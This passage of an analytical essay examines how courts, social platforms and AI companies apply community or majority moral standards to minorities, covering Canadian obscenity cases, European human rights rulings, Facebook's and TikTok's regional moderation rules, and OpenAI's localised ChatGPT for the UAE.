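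The shop also argued that the community standard itself was unfair to gay people, because a heterosexual majority determined what was tolerable. Binnie disagreed. He wrote that concern for minority expression was one of the main reasons for using a national standard, and that *Butler* penalised harmful material regardless of sexual orientation. In his view, officers had applied a neutral law in a discriminatory way. The majority struck down only a rule that made importers prove their goods were not obscene. Three dissenting judges would also have struck down the customs ban on obscene goods.

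Ryder (2001), in *The Little Sisters Case*, thought it implausible that the law had nothing to do with the officers' failures. His criticism is persuasive. The law left junior officials to decide what Canadians would find degrading, without requiring them to consult anyone, so it is not surprising that some mistook unfamiliar kinds of sex for degrading ones.

The ruling did not give the shop much practical protection either. Xtra's *Little Sister's still needs a babysitter* pointed out that officers could still seize books and an importer still had to appeal through several levels of officials. The government had to prove obscenity only when a dispute reached court, and small shops could not afford to appeal every seizure. Little Sisters soon began a second case over further seizures and asked for public money to pay for it in advance. The Supreme Court refused in 2007, as the Centre for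 Constitutional Studies' *Little Sisters Refused Advance Costs to Battle Canada Customs* (2007) reports.

### Labaye drops the community

Jean-Paul Labaye ran L'Orage, a private club in Montreal where members met for group sex. The club interviewed applicants, charged a fee and kept the rooms behind a coded lock. A court convicted Labaye of keeping a "bawdy-house" for acts of indecency. Judges defined indecency by the same tolerance test as obscenity.

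In *R. v. Labaye* (2005) the Supreme Court acquitted him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin asked who "the community" was in a society whose members hold divergent views, and how anyone could know whether it would tolerate conduct it had never heard of. In practice, she wrote, the test had served as "a proxy for the personal views of expert witnesses, judges and jurors". She replaced it with a test in which the prosecution must prove two things beyond reasonable doubt:

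1. **The conduct is harmful in a way the law already recognises.** It must cause harm, or a significant risk of harm, that threatens a value endorsed by the constitution or a similar fundamental law, such as liberty or equality. It might do so by confronting people with sex they have not chosen to see, by predisposing others to anti-social behaviour, or by injuring the participants physically or psychologically. Courts may recognise other kinds of harm later.
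2. **The harm is serious enough.** Its degree must be incompatible with the proper functioning of society.

The case against L'Orage did not meet even the first requirement. Nobody saw the sex unwillingly, everyone had agreed to take part, and there was no evidence that the members treated anyone worse as a result. It no longer mattered how many Canadians would have disapproved. McLachlin acknowledged that judges would still have to make value judgments, but she told them to watch for their own prejudices, to rely on evidence in most cases and to explain their reasoning.

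The two dissenting judges, Michel Bastarache and Louis LeBel, thought the community had a right to protect its values. Xtra's *Supreme Court rules in favour of sex clubs* quotes their complaint that the harm test "strips of all relevance" the social values Canadians want to protect. They said Canadians consider acts such as incest and bestiality unacceptable whether or not they cause social harm. Many people would agree, but Parliament has banned those acts by name, in laws that voters can read and legislators can amend. The community standard allowed judges to punish acts that Parliament had not described.

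Later courts have not always demanded evidence of harm. Jochelson and Gacek reviewed 48 decisions that cite *Labaye* and concluded that judges still fill gaps in the evidence with their own tastes. In one case, a man had worn only shoes and a phone holder at a Tim Horton's drive-through. The judge decided that the harm was too slight for indecency, but convicted him because he had disturbed public order. In another, a man had exposed himself in a car with a sex worker in a well-lit school car park. The judge upheld the conviction without expert evidence because he thought the harm was obvious. Many of the 48 decisions mention *Labaye* only in passing, and few people would disagree with the car park conviction. So the review shows that judges still have a lot of discretion, but not that they have used it against minorities.

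### A schoolbook in England and gay men in Northern Ireland

The European Court of Human Rights had to decide early on how far moral standards could differ between countries that had signed the same human rights treaty. The court leaves national authorities some latitude, called the *margin of appreciation*, which it explained most famously in *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976).

Richard Handyside published an English edition of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish guide for schoolchildren that included frank advice on sex. London police seized copies in 1971, and a court convicted him under the obscenity law and fined him £50. The book was on sale in much of Europe, and a prosecution in Scotland had failed. The European Court nevertheless found no violation of free expression, by 13 votes to 1. It reasoned that European countries did not share a uniform view of morals, and that national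 authorities were better placed to judge what morality required because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries".

The judges limited the margin by keeping the final decision for themselves and stating that free expression protects ideas that "offend, shock or disturb" any part of the population. They did not explain how a court should choose between protecting such ideas and protecting the people they shock.

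*Dudgeon v. the United Kingdom* (1981) tested whether a majority's moral opinion could justify criminalising sex between men. England had legalised private sex between men over 21 in 1967, but Northern Ireland had not. In 1976 police searched the Belfast home of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay rights activist, found his diaries and questioned him for hours about his sex life, but did not prosecute him. The British government proposed to change the law but dropped the plan in 1979 after strong local opposition, including a petition organised by the Protestant politician Ian Paisley.

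The Strasbourg judges accepted that this opposition was sincere and that moral standards in Northern Ireland might differ from those in England. They still ruled for Dudgeon, by 15 votes to 4. They reasoned that sex was one of the most intimate parts of private life, so a government needed particularly serious reasons to interfere. Public shock at what consenting adults did in private could not by itself justify criminal penalties. The judges also noted that the authorities had rarely enforced the law against men over 21, and that no harm to public morals seemed to have followed.

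One of the dissenters, the Cypriot judge Mehmed Zekia, argued that the majority in a democracy is entitled to respect for its beliefs too. But legalising gay sex did not require Northern Ireland's Protestants and Catholics to change their beliefs or do anything, whereas the old law could have sent Dudgeon to prison.

### The Catholic majority in Tyrol

In May 1985 the Otto-Preminger-Institut, which ran an art cinema in Innsbruck, planned to show Werner Schroeter's film *Das Liebeskonzil*. It portrays God as a senile old man who, with Christ and the Virgin Mary, agrees to let the Devil punish humanity with syphilis. The cinema scheduled the showings for ten in the evening, described the film's subject in its programme, and announced that nobody under 17 could attend. The local Catholic diocese complained, and the authorities seized the film before the first showing.

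In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), six of the nine Strasbourg judges found no violation. They said they could not disregard that Catholicism was the religion of the "overwhelming majority of Tyroleans", about 87% of the population. The authorities had acted to keep religious peace and to stop people from feeling that their beliefs were under attack.

This is difficult to reconcile with *Dudgeon*. In both cases most local people objected to something they could easily avoid. A Catholic in Innsbruck would have had to read the programme, buy a ticket and sit through the film to see what it showed. As the three dissenting judges argued, this made it unlikely that anyone would see the film unwillingly. The main difference was that the Court treated Dudgeon's sex life as private and intimate, and the film as public speech about religion, on which Europe had no common standard.

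Local knowledge also looks less reliable in hindsight. When a theatre staged the original play in Innsbruck in October 1992, several people complained, but prosecutors dropped the matter. Tyrol may have become more tolerant in seven years, or the officials may have exaggerated the danger in 1985.

### Bayev and the rulings around it

In *Bayev and Others v. Russia* (2017), the European Court considered a government's use of public hostility to justify restricting a minority's rights. Russian courts had fined three gay activists for displaying banners, one of which read "Homosexuality is normal", near a school, a children's library and a government building. Regional laws, and later a national one, banned promoting homosexuality to minors. The government argued that most Russians disapproved of homosexuality and that children needed protection.

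The judges ruled against Russia by six votes to one. They held that making a minority's rights depend on the majority's acceptance would be incompatible with the values of the human rights treaty. They said public opinion could help to justify extending people's rights but not narrowing them. On the claim of harm, they found that the government could neither explain how a banner would change a child's sexual orientation nor offer scientific evidence that it would.

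Later judgments confirmed this approach. In January 2023 a larger panel, the Grand Chamber, decided in *Fedotova and Others v. Russia* that governments must give same-sex couples some form of legal recognition, whatever the majority thinks. A week later, in *Macatė v. Lithuania*, it considered a book of fairy tales, some of them about same-sex couples. A Lithuanian university had suspended the book's distribution and then put it back on sale with labels warning that it might harm children under 14. The judges ruled unanimously that this violated the author's freedom of expression, because the restrictions aimed only to limit children's access to information about same-sex relationships. The American proposal to label television programmes with transgender characters raises much the same question.

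*Fedotova* still lets governments choose the form of recognition, and they do not have to allow same-sex couples to marry. Minorities have had less success on other subjects. Three weeks after *Bayev*, in *Belcacemi and Oussar v. Belgium*, the court upheld Belgium's ban on full-face veils, which two Muslim women had challenged. The court accepted, as it had for France in 2014, that people in Belgium regarded a visible face as part of "living together". Most of the public did not wear such veils or want to. If a minority's rights must not depend on the majority's acceptance, it is hard to see why the majority's idea of sociable behaviour should decide what these women may wear in the street. The judges could reply that a ban on covering one's face does not condemn anyone's identity or beliefs, though the women would probably disagree.

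### Benvenisti's argument

In *Margin of Appreciation, Consensus, and Universal Standards* (1999), the legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti suggested instead that deference should depend on whom a restriction burdens. If it affects everyone in a country in roughly the same way, voters who dislike it can remove the politicians responsible, so foreign judges have little reason to interfere. But if the majority restricts a minority, the policy doesn't burden most voters, and the minority can't outvote them. National politicians, and sometimes national judges, share the majority's outlook or depend on its support. Benvenisti thought an international court is most useful in these cases and should leave little or no margin.

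He also criticised the practice of looking for a European consensus before limiting a government's discretion. A minority that loses elections in one country has often lost them in others too, so counting the countries that protect it may only add up the decisions of several majorities. Dudgeon benefited from this method because most of Europe had already stopped prosecuting gay men. Thirty years earlier, the same count would have weakened his case.

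One reply is that elected governments, unlike foreign judges, have a democratic mandate. Lord Hoffmann, a senior British judge, argued in his 2009 lecture *The Universality of Human Rights* that rights are universal in the abstract but national in their application. He thought the European Court had no mandate to replace each country's compromises with uniform rules. European governments supported a milder version of this view when they added the margin of appreciation to the treaty's preamble, a change that took effect in 2021.

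The other reply is that local officials know local conditions better. A judge in Strasbourg may not know whether a film will start a riot in Innsbruck, or what a symbol means in a town with a history of sectarian violence. This is a good reason to listen to local officials about facts, but a weaker reason to let them decide whose interests count. The customs officers who stopped books on their way to Little Sisters were local, and officials who know the majority's feelings well may know very little about the minority's.

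Hoffmann's objection is stronger, since any court that protects minorities will sometimes overrule a majority that was right. But it applies best to policies that most people might one day want to reverse for their own sake. Gay men in Northern Ireland had little hope of winning an election on the issue, and the government in London had already backed down once.

Benvenisti's approach is also hard to apply in practice, because judges have to decide who the majority and the minority are. In *Butler*, the Canadian court wanted to protect women from men who might imitate violent pornography, and the police then used the ruling against a magazine made by and for women. In the veil cases, governments claimed to be defending women's equality against a religious practice. A group can be a majority in one respect and vulnerable in another, so judges still have to consider what each group loses.

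### Which remedy changed more

Since *Labaye*, Canadian prosecutors have had to prove harm to convict someone of indecency, and showing that 90% of Canadians disapprove is not enough. This protects minorities that judges have never thought about, such as the members of L'Orage, without anyone having to list them. But people can redescribe disapproval as harm, as the judge in the 1992 customs case apparently did and as Russia did in *Bayev*. A harm test therefore protects a minority only if someone insists on evidence of harm, and the same would be true of a harm test written for an AI system.

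The European Court still defers to governments, but less than it used to on some subjects. It now gives them very little latitude to criminalise gay sex or ban speech about it, but more latitude to regulate religion and dress. Governments can predict fairly well how the court will rule on a subject it has already considered. Minorities whose cases concern subjects on which the court defers more, such as women who wear the full veil, may get much less help.

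There is better evidence that the European approach changed outcomes. Britain legalised sex between men in Northern Ireland in 1982, a year after *Dudgeon*. The court made similar rulings against Ireland in 1988 and Cyprus in 1993, and each changed its law about five years later. All three countries might have changed their laws eventually without a judgment, since attitudes were shifting across Europe.

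Laurence Helfer and Erik Voeten tried to separate the court's influence from this general trend in *International Courts as Agents of Legal Change* (2014). They matched its judgments on gay and transgender rights with the laws of every member country, and compared changes in those laws with changes on related issues the court had not ruled on. A judgment against one country made other countries substantially more likely to change their own laws. The effect was especially large where public acceptance was low, provided that national courts could apply the Strasbourg rulings or the government was not ideologically opposed. This suggests the court did more than confirm what majorities already wanted.

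The court can't do much about a government that refuses to comply. In December 2022, a few months after it ceased to be a party to the treaty, Russia extended its ban on "propaganda" aimed at minors to cover people of all ages. Lithuania's Constitutional Court, by contrast, struck down the provision behind the fairy-tale case in December 2024.

The Canadian evidence is harder to interpret. Benedet counted 18 obscenity cases from 1992 to 1996 and only about ten in the next sixteen years, but most of that decline came before *Labaye*. She attributes the low numbers partly to the difficulty of proving harm and partly to the spread of violent pornography, which made such material look normal. Police had also shifted their focus to child pornography, and at least 283 of those cases had reached a final verdict by 2012.

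Two acquittals show why it is difficult to credit the harm test with more lenient results. In 2004, under the old standard, a British Columbia judge acquitted a man who sold violent sadomasochistic videos, because similar material was so widely available that Canadians evidently tolerated it. In 2007, after *Labaye*, the Quebec Court of Appeal acquitted a man who had photographed a bound woman, because nobody had proved harm. The first defence, however, depends on the material being common, so it would be much less useful to a small minority whose books few shops stock.

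*Labaye* had its clearest effect on sex clubs. The Supreme Court acquitted the owner of another Montreal club on the same day, and a Toronto bathhouse owner, Peter Bochove, told Xtra that the decision would end police raids on bathhouses, where gay men met for sex. Parliament repealed the bawdy-house offence in 2019. But at the border, where the Court had found discrimination, officers could still rule on a book first and leave the bookshop to appeal.

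## Regional content rules at Facebook and TikTok

By early 2017 Facebook was reviewing more than a hundred million pieces of content a month, and hardly any of its decisions came before a judge. It called its rules the Community Standards. Albert (2023) points out in *Imagine a Community* that this phrase also comes from American obscenity law. The rules applied to almost two billion people, who had never agreed on a common standard.

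Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed letting users in each region vote on its default content rules. TikTok wrote stricter rules for countries it considered conservative, and the public learned of them only through a leak.

### Zuckerberg's plan for regional defaults

Zuckerberg described his idea in an open letter in February 2017, which Ingram (2017) reprinted in *Here’s the Full Text of Mark Zuckerberg’s Manifesto*. He admitted that Facebook had wrongly removed videos about police violence and a famous news photograph of a naked child in the Vietnam War. He blamed such mistakes mainly on the scale of the work, but he also doubted that one set of rules could suit everybody. Europeans, for example, complained more often than others when Facebook removed nudity. He proposed the following system:

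1. Facebook asks all users where they draw the line on nudity, violence, graphic content and profanity. It repeats the questions from time to time, and users can change their answers whenever they like.
2. Users who don't answer get the setting that most people in their region chose, "like a referendum".
3. AI software identifies what each post contains. Facebook then hides the post from users whose settings exclude it, or shows them a warning first.
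4. Facebook deletes a post for everyone only if it goes beyond the most permissive setting on offer.
5. Facebook continues to block whatever local law forbids.

Much of the software did not exist yet. Zuckerberg hoped it would handle some cases that year, but expected others to take many years.

The plan avoided some weaknesses of American obscenity law. A strict region would not limit what people elsewhere could see, whereas a Memphis jury could. Nobody would have to guess what the neighbours found acceptable, because Facebook would count what people chose for themselves. In places relaxed about nudity, the default might even have been more permissive than Facebook's existing rule. That would have been an improvement on obscenity law, where Albert argues that local variation seems only ever to add restrictions.

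But users would be saying what they wanted to see themselves, which is a poor guide to what others should see. Unlike Canada's tolerance test, Zuckerberg's plan did not distinguish between the two. If a man chose not to see images of gay couples, as he is entitled to, Facebook would count his choice towards hiding them from every neighbour who hadn't answered, even if he didn't mind what his neighbours saw.

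### A wedding photograph

Zuckerberg did not propose a setting for images of same-sex affection, but suppose Facebook had added one in a region with ten million users. Of the two million who answer the question, 1.2 million choose to hide such images and 800,000 choose to see them. The other eight million never open the settings, so Facebook hides the images from them as well. As a result, 9.2 million people don't see the images, although only 12% of users asked for that.

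One of the eight million is a woman whose cousin posts a photograph of himself kissing his husband at their wedding. The photograph breaks no rule, so Facebook leaves it up. Depending on how Facebook applies the default, she either sees a warning over the photograph or isn't shown it at all. A photograph of her brother kissing his wife at their wedding appears in her feed without a warning. She has never objected to gay couples, but if she sees the warning on her cousin's photograph, she may conclude that most people around her do.

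She can change her setting if she knows about it. Her cousin can change his too, to see other gay couples' pictures, but he can't make his own picture appear in his relatives' feeds. Personal settings protect what members of a minority can see much more than their ability to be seen by others, which is often the reason for posting a wedding photograph.

Even a setting that lets users choose what they see could put them at risk. In a country where homosexuality is illegal, a user who asked to see same-sex couples would leave a record that the police might demand from Facebook. A teenager who shares a phone with a parent might be afraid to change the setting.

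The global outer limit would not help the cousin, because it restricted only what people could post. It prevented regions from voting to allow content such as terrorist propaganda, but any region could still vote to hide a harmless picture if Facebook offered the option. The exception for local law could only remove more content.

The choice of categories would therefore matter a great deal. With the four that Zuckerberg listed, a majority could not vote against gay couples directly, but it might do so indirectly. *Mark Zuckerberg* (Hackett, 2017) quotes him as saying that in some places an image can be "over the line" because of a pose, even without nudity. If Facebook offered a setting for suggestive images, its software might classify two men kissing as suggestive and a man kissing a woman as romantic. A regional vote to restrict suggestive images would then block only the first, even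 though voters were never asked about homosexuality.

Zuckerberg also did not say how large a region would be. A gay neighbourhood in a big city might vote for a tolerant default, but its votes would have little effect if Facebook treated the whole country as one region.

### What became of the plan

Facebook had already tried letting its users vote on its policies, but few took part. In April 2009 it asked them to choose between its old and new policy documents, and said the result would be valid only if 30% of its roughly 200 million users voted. Only 0.32% did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). In December 2012 Facebook held a vote on whether to abolish such votes. Of the 668,125 people who voted, 87% wanted to keep them, but turnout was far below 30% of Facebook's billion users, and Facebook abolished the votes.

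Tech Policy Press calls these votes "dupe process", meaning they looked fair but were never likely to change anything. The 2017 plan was better in this respect, since Facebook would have asked users directly and Zuckerberg set no minimum turnout. But without a minimum, a small group with strong feelings could choose the default for a whole region. The Parents Television Council's email campaigns to the FCC show how easily an organised group can do this when most people don't respond.

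Facebook never introduced the regional referendums. In an April 2018 interview with Vox (2018), Zuckerberg imagined an independent appeal body, "almost like a Supreme Court", whose decisions would reflect the values of people all over the world. That November he wrote a longer note on the subject, a copy of which appears in correspondence released by the Dutch Ministry of Health (2020). Facebook would now set the default itself, showing everyone less of the content that came close to breaking the rules unless they opted out.

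Zuckerberg still thought that personal controls might eventually allow more flexible standards for nudity. But he would not consider permitting more content until AI could reliably hide it from people who didn't want to see it. Of the content that Facebook removed, its software found 96% of the nudity before anyone reported it, but only 52% of the hate speech. For some types of content, human reviewers made the wrong decision more than one time in ten. These figures suggest that the technology was not ready for the 2017 plan.

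The appeal body became the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. Facebook kept a common set of rules and said in *Updating the Values That Inform Our Community Standards* (2019) that it worked hard to account for local differences in what words mean and how they affect people, while applying its policies consistently.

Global rules can encode prejudice too, especially if they follow opinion in the company's home country. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's parent company, Meta, would moderate much less. He said the recent elections felt like a "cultural tipping point", according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Meta's revised rules on hateful conduct let users call people mentally ill because they were gay or transgender, although the rules generally prohibited such insults against protected groups. Prospect objected that Meta was designing its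 changes to placate people in a polarised United States and would then apply them to everyone else. Eight years earlier Zuckerberg had written that people in California were "not best positioned" to identify the world's norms.

### TikTok's bans on gay content

In September 2019 The Guardian reported on leaked guidelines for TikTok's moderators. According to the magazine Dazed, TikTok had general rules, a "strict" set for countries with conservative morals, and further sets for individual countries. The strict set banned "partially naked buttocks", for example, and specified how much cleavage a woman could show.

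The rules on homosexuality were much broader. Dazed lists four kinds of content that TikTok banned:

- gay couples holding hands, touching or kissing
- reports about gay groups, including news, music, television programmes and pictures
- support for gay rights, such as parades and slogans
- the "promotion of homosexuality"

PinkNews' *TikTok censored all positive LGBT content in countries deemed conservative* reports that TikTok also banned alcohol and depictions of "non-Islamic gods", and places all these bans in the strict set. But TikTok's reply referred specifically to Turkey, and Out's *TikTok Banned LGBTQ+ Content and Mocking Trump in Certain Countries* mentions a ban in "at least one country", so it is unclear how many other countries the bans covered.

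In Turkey, TikTok's bans went well beyond the law. Homosexuality, drinking alcohol and worshipping gods other than Islam's are all legal there. The authorities had banned Istanbul's Pride march every year since 2015, so TikTok's rule on parades was at least close to official policy. But no Turkish law prevented two men from holding hands in a video or a Hindu from filming a family shrine.

Nothing in the reports suggests that TikTok asked people in Turkey what they found acceptable. Its staff may not even have been trying to guess what the public thought. Techdirt's *China-Based TikTok Actively Banning The Gay Away* observes that the rules covered many things governments disliked but had not outlawed. A company growing quickly in a country has a strong reason to avoid annoying its officials, and much less reason to worry about a few gay users whose videos disappear. If that was TikTok's motive,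 it was anticipating the government's wishes and presenting them as local sensitivity.

TikTok told The Guardian that it no longer used the guidelines on gay content in Turkey. Out reports that TikTok said it had ended the bans earlier in 2019. A spokesperson said the company had made "significant progress in establishing a more robust localised approach" and was consulting local organisations and independent advisers. PinkNews was sceptical because local moderators could still remove gay content at their discretion. Being local would not make these moderators fairer to gay people, just as it had not made Canada's customs officers fairer.

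### TikTok's regional rules in 2025 and 2026

TikTok now says openly that it applies its rules differently in different places. The company said in its *Community Principles* (2023) that it did this so as not to "impose one region's values on another", while keeping internationally recognised human rights as a baseline. Grover (2025), TikTok's head of trust and safety, promised more information about these differences in *Create, discover, and connect on TikTok with simpler and stronger Community Guidelines*.

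TikTok's guidelines that took effect in September 2025, attached to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), prohibit attacking people because of their sexual orientation or gender identity. They also prohibit promoting programmes that try to change either. These rules have no regional exception, a considerable change from 2019.

TikTok does vary some other rules by region. It may remove or hide content that disparages religion in regions where it thinks such content is more likely to cause harm, and in some regions it bans livestreams in which adults kiss intimately, behave in a sexualised way or use sexually explicit language. Both rules are far narrower than the old bans, and neither singles out gay people or a particular religion.

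The rules could still affect minorities unequally. If TikTok removes criticism of religion because believers might react violently, a gay Muslim who criticises a preacher loses the post because of what other people might do. Austrian officials used a similar argument about religious peace when they seized *Das Liebeskonzil*. The rule on kissing is neutral as written, but moderators have to judge which kisses are "intimate", and they may be quicker to call a kiss intimate when both people are men. TikTok does not identify the regions in either rule, so a user may not know that a stricter standard applies until a livestream stops.

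TikTok can also limit a video's audience without removing it. It considers "cultural practices" when deciding which videos are eligible for recommendation in its For You feed. People can still find an ineligible video by searching, but TikTok won't recommend it in the feed.

A new joint venture took over TikTok in the United States in January 2026 and kept the 2025 guidelines. In August, TikTok announced that a new version would replace them on 24 September, according to a policy-tracking site (*Community Guidelines*, 2026).

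### A counted majority and a company's guess

Any comparison somewhat favors Facebook, because Zuckerberg's plan was never implemented, whereas TikTok enforced its bans. Still, the plan would have been better for gay users in Turkey in an important way, because they could have chosen to see gay content whatever the majority wanted. TikTok removed it for everyone, including people who were looking for it.

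A vote would also have corrected some of TikTok's mistakes about what the majority wanted to see. Many people in Turkey drink, and they might well have chosen to see videos of friends sharing a bottle of wine. Gay couples would probably have gained less. If most voters preferred not to see two men holding hands, Facebook would have hidden such videos from everyone who hadn't chosen a setting. Even with an accurate measure of local opinion, the company would have applied the majority's prejudice to people who had never expressed it.

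It might also have been harder to persuade Facebook to change such a default. Albert argues that platforms and courts have used the word "community" as cover for decisions that were neither predictable nor accountable. TikTok's secret rules fit that description well, but once journalists exposed them, the company had to answer for them and said it had already dropped them. Facebook could have answered the same criticism by saying it was only respecting a vote.

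## OpenAI's localised ChatGPT and the version for the United Arab Emirates

TikTok used regional standards to decide which posts people could see, and Facebook considered doing the same. When an AI company localises a chatbot, the standards affect what its own model writes, and a user who gets a slanted answer can't easily find out what someone abroad would have been told.

On 6 February 2026, OpenAI published a policy on how far it would adapt ChatGPT to individual countries. The same day, the Semafor article *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was making a version for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. The policy protects users of the ordinary ChatGPT fairly well, but it promises much less about versions that governments commission.

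### What localisation may change

The policy is part of a programme called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI says that few countries can build the most advanced models, and that governments want "sovereign AI they can build with us" instead of a translated product. The one pilot it describes is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows local curricula and teaching methods.

The limits on localisation come from OpenAI's Model Spec, which ranks rules by authority in its October 2025 version. Nobody can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Developers and users can override many of the others with an explicit instruction. The model may also set aside a rule classed as a guideline if the context suggests it should. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a December 2025 update that added rules for teenagers and made only minor edits elsewhere, so the rules on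 localisation were probably the same in February.

| Commitment | ChatGPT for consumers | Products run by developers and organisations |
|---|---|---|
| No help with persecution, mass surveillance or "targeted or scaled exclusion" | Required | Required |
| No slurs or demeaning language about protected groups | Required | Required |
| Localisation may change language or tone, but not the balance of facts | Required, unless the law demands a change | Encouraged |
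| Easy access to safety-critical information | Required | Encouraged |
| Openness about significant changes to the model's behaviour | Required | Encouraged |

No government can have the bans on persecution and demeaning language removed. OpenAI doesn't insist on the other commitments outside its consumer products because they "may not make sense in all cases". A debating society, for instance, might want a chatbot that argues only one side. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and it answers users accordingly. OpenAI acknowledges that those users may not know the developer has changed the default.

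When local law forces ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. It must also identify anything it adds because of the law. This is much better than TikTok's secret rules, because a user who learns that a law removed part of an answer has no reason to conclude that their neighbours objected to it.

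The promise to preserve the balance of facts is harder to apply because OpenAI doesn't specify whose opinion counts. It tells the model to give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". If acceptance meant national opinion, a model in Nigeria could give the case for same-sex marriage a single sentence, and OpenAI could still call the answer balanced.

The rule against avoiding a topic because it is sensitive is also only a guideline, so localisation may override it. In OpenAI's example, the model should directly answer a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Stricter rules still forbid slanted answers, but a localised ChatGPT that declined to discuss a subject might break only the guideline.

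On most moral questions, the model should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When discussing the *jirga*, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, for example, the model should explain why people value it and mention the criticism that some of its rulings violate human rights. It should not add that modern courts should replace the *jirga*. This approach respects a local norm without deferring to it, because the model describes the norm but does not apply it to the user.

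### What Semafor reported

OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the special version is for the UAE government's own use. Albergotti also reports that OpenAI will keep offering the global ChatGPT in the country. It will work much as it does elsewhere, except that OpenAI plans to adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and to tell users when it does so.

The more controversial details come from Albergotti's unnamed sources, who said that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, to accommodate the UAE's language, political outlook and restrictions on speech. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hopes the chatbot will take a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is plausible because G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. But the claim comes from a single anonymous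 source, and it does not show that OpenAI has agreed.

Albergotti also gives a hypothetical example about the global ChatGPT. If a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, someone there who asked about gay rights might get a message saying that the request breaks local law. Albergotti does not report that OpenAI has planned such a restriction for the UAE or anywhere else.

OpenAI is fine-tuning an existing model for the UAE because training a new one would cost too much. One aim is to improve the model's command of the local dialect. Bhatia and colleagues found that fine-tuning can change a model's values as well as its language, so OpenAI would need to check the UAE version's political answers even if it only meant to improve the Arabic.

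OpenAI has a financial reason to please the UAE. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Altman was seeking another $50 billion when Albergotti's report appeared.

### One question in three versions of ChatGPT

Suppose a hotel worker asks the global ChatGPT for the main arguments for and against same-sex marriage. In a country with no law against discussing the subject, ChatGPT should set out both sides fairly. It may mention that most people nearby oppose same-sex marriage, but it should not weaken the case in favour to suit them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, its own standing instructions to the model, to compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledges in the same article that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so the worker may not always get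 the answer the rules require.

Now suppose the worker lives in a country that bans the promotion of homosexuality. OpenAI would have to decide whether a list of arguments counts as promotion. If OpenAI decides that it does, ChatGPT might give only the arguments against same-sex marriage, with a notice that the law prevents it from giving the others. The exception for legal compliance allows this unbalanced answer, and the worker would at least know to look elsewhere.

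A vague law makes such a notice less reliable. A cautious company may remove more than the law requires, as TikTok did in Turkey, and would then be using the notice to blame the law for its own decision. OpenAI's red-line principles take priority over its duty to obey local law. If a government demanded the names of everyone who asked about gay rights so that it could arrest them, OpenAI's commitments on persecution and privacy should lead it to refuse.

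In the third case, a civil servant puts the same question to a version that the government commissioned for its staff. The government might have told the model to give only the official position. Under the 2025 Spec, an explicit instruction from a developer can override both the rule on objectivity and the rule against misleading users. The civil servant could then read several arguments against same-sex marriage with no sign that opposing arguments had been left out.

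The rule on legal omissions would probably not help. OpenAI's February policy lists it among the commitments for consumer products, although the Spec itself does not limit it to those products. Even if the rule covers a government's version, it applies only to what the law requires, so it would not cover a mere preference for one political line.

The model still could not write insults about gay people or help officials hunt for them. OpenAI has also promised not to let its models be used for large-scale manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". A chatbot that repeats a ruler's opinions to thousands of officials might break that promise, but the wording is too general to be sure, so OpenAI would have to decide whether its own customer's use was acceptable.

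OpenAI points out that people who want a transparent version can always use its consumer products. This may be easier in the UAE than in most places, since OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced that the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. But the civil servant would have to suspect that the office version was slanted before thinking to check it against another.

### A government's values and a community's

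A developer can be wrong about a community's standard. If OpenAI assumed that young Saudi husbands opposed women working, the survey by Bursztyn and colleagues would show otherwise. A survey of residents can't correct a government's political line in this way, because the government decides what the line is. Even if every resident disagreed with the monarchy, a chatbot that repeated the monarchy's views would still be following the government's line accurately.

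The case for deferring to communities therefore does not easily extend to governments. If most residents can't vote a government out, its instructions are weak evidence of the norms they share. OpenAI explains that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. But when the models follow a government customer's instructions, the government makes those moral judgments instead.

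This is reasonable for some work. A British civil servant who drafts a minister's letter is supposed to set out the minister's position, and a drafting tool that kept adding the opposition's would be unhelpful. A chatbot that follows the official line is harder to defend when it teaches history or advises a patient. Albergotti describes the special version only as a tool for government, but OpenAI's wider partnership with the UAE includes education and healthcare, so it matters where the government's version is used.

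Governments are sometimes more tolerant than the people they govern. A chatbot that followed the South African state's position on marriage would write the wedding speech in Durban, whereas one that followed majority opinion might not. A minority may therefore sometimes be safer with a chatbot that follows the government's values than with one that follows majority opinion. But officials can change their position overnight, and a minority with no political influence could then lose that protection.

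### Who in the UAE has a say

About nine in ten people in the UAE are foreign nationals, many from South Asia, and they cannot vote. Selected citizens elect half the members of an advisory council, but the ruling families hold the power. A chatbot that expressed the values of most residents would have to reflect the values of people from Kerala and Manila at least as much as those of people from Abu Dhabi. The chatbot is most likely to express the values of a small minority, so the usual worry about majority bias does not quite fit.

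Albergotti describes a project involving OpenAI, G42 and the government, and mentions no role for migrants, religious minorities or ordinary citizens. On Benvenisti's argument about the European Court, outsiders should defer least in a case like this.

The government's version could affect even residents who never use it. Suppose a migrant builder complains that an employer has kept his passport, and a labour official asks the chatbot to summarise the complaint. If the chatbot has learned to present the country's treatment of migrants favourably, it might leave out the most serious part. The builder would probably never learn that a chatbot wrote the summary, so he could not object to it.

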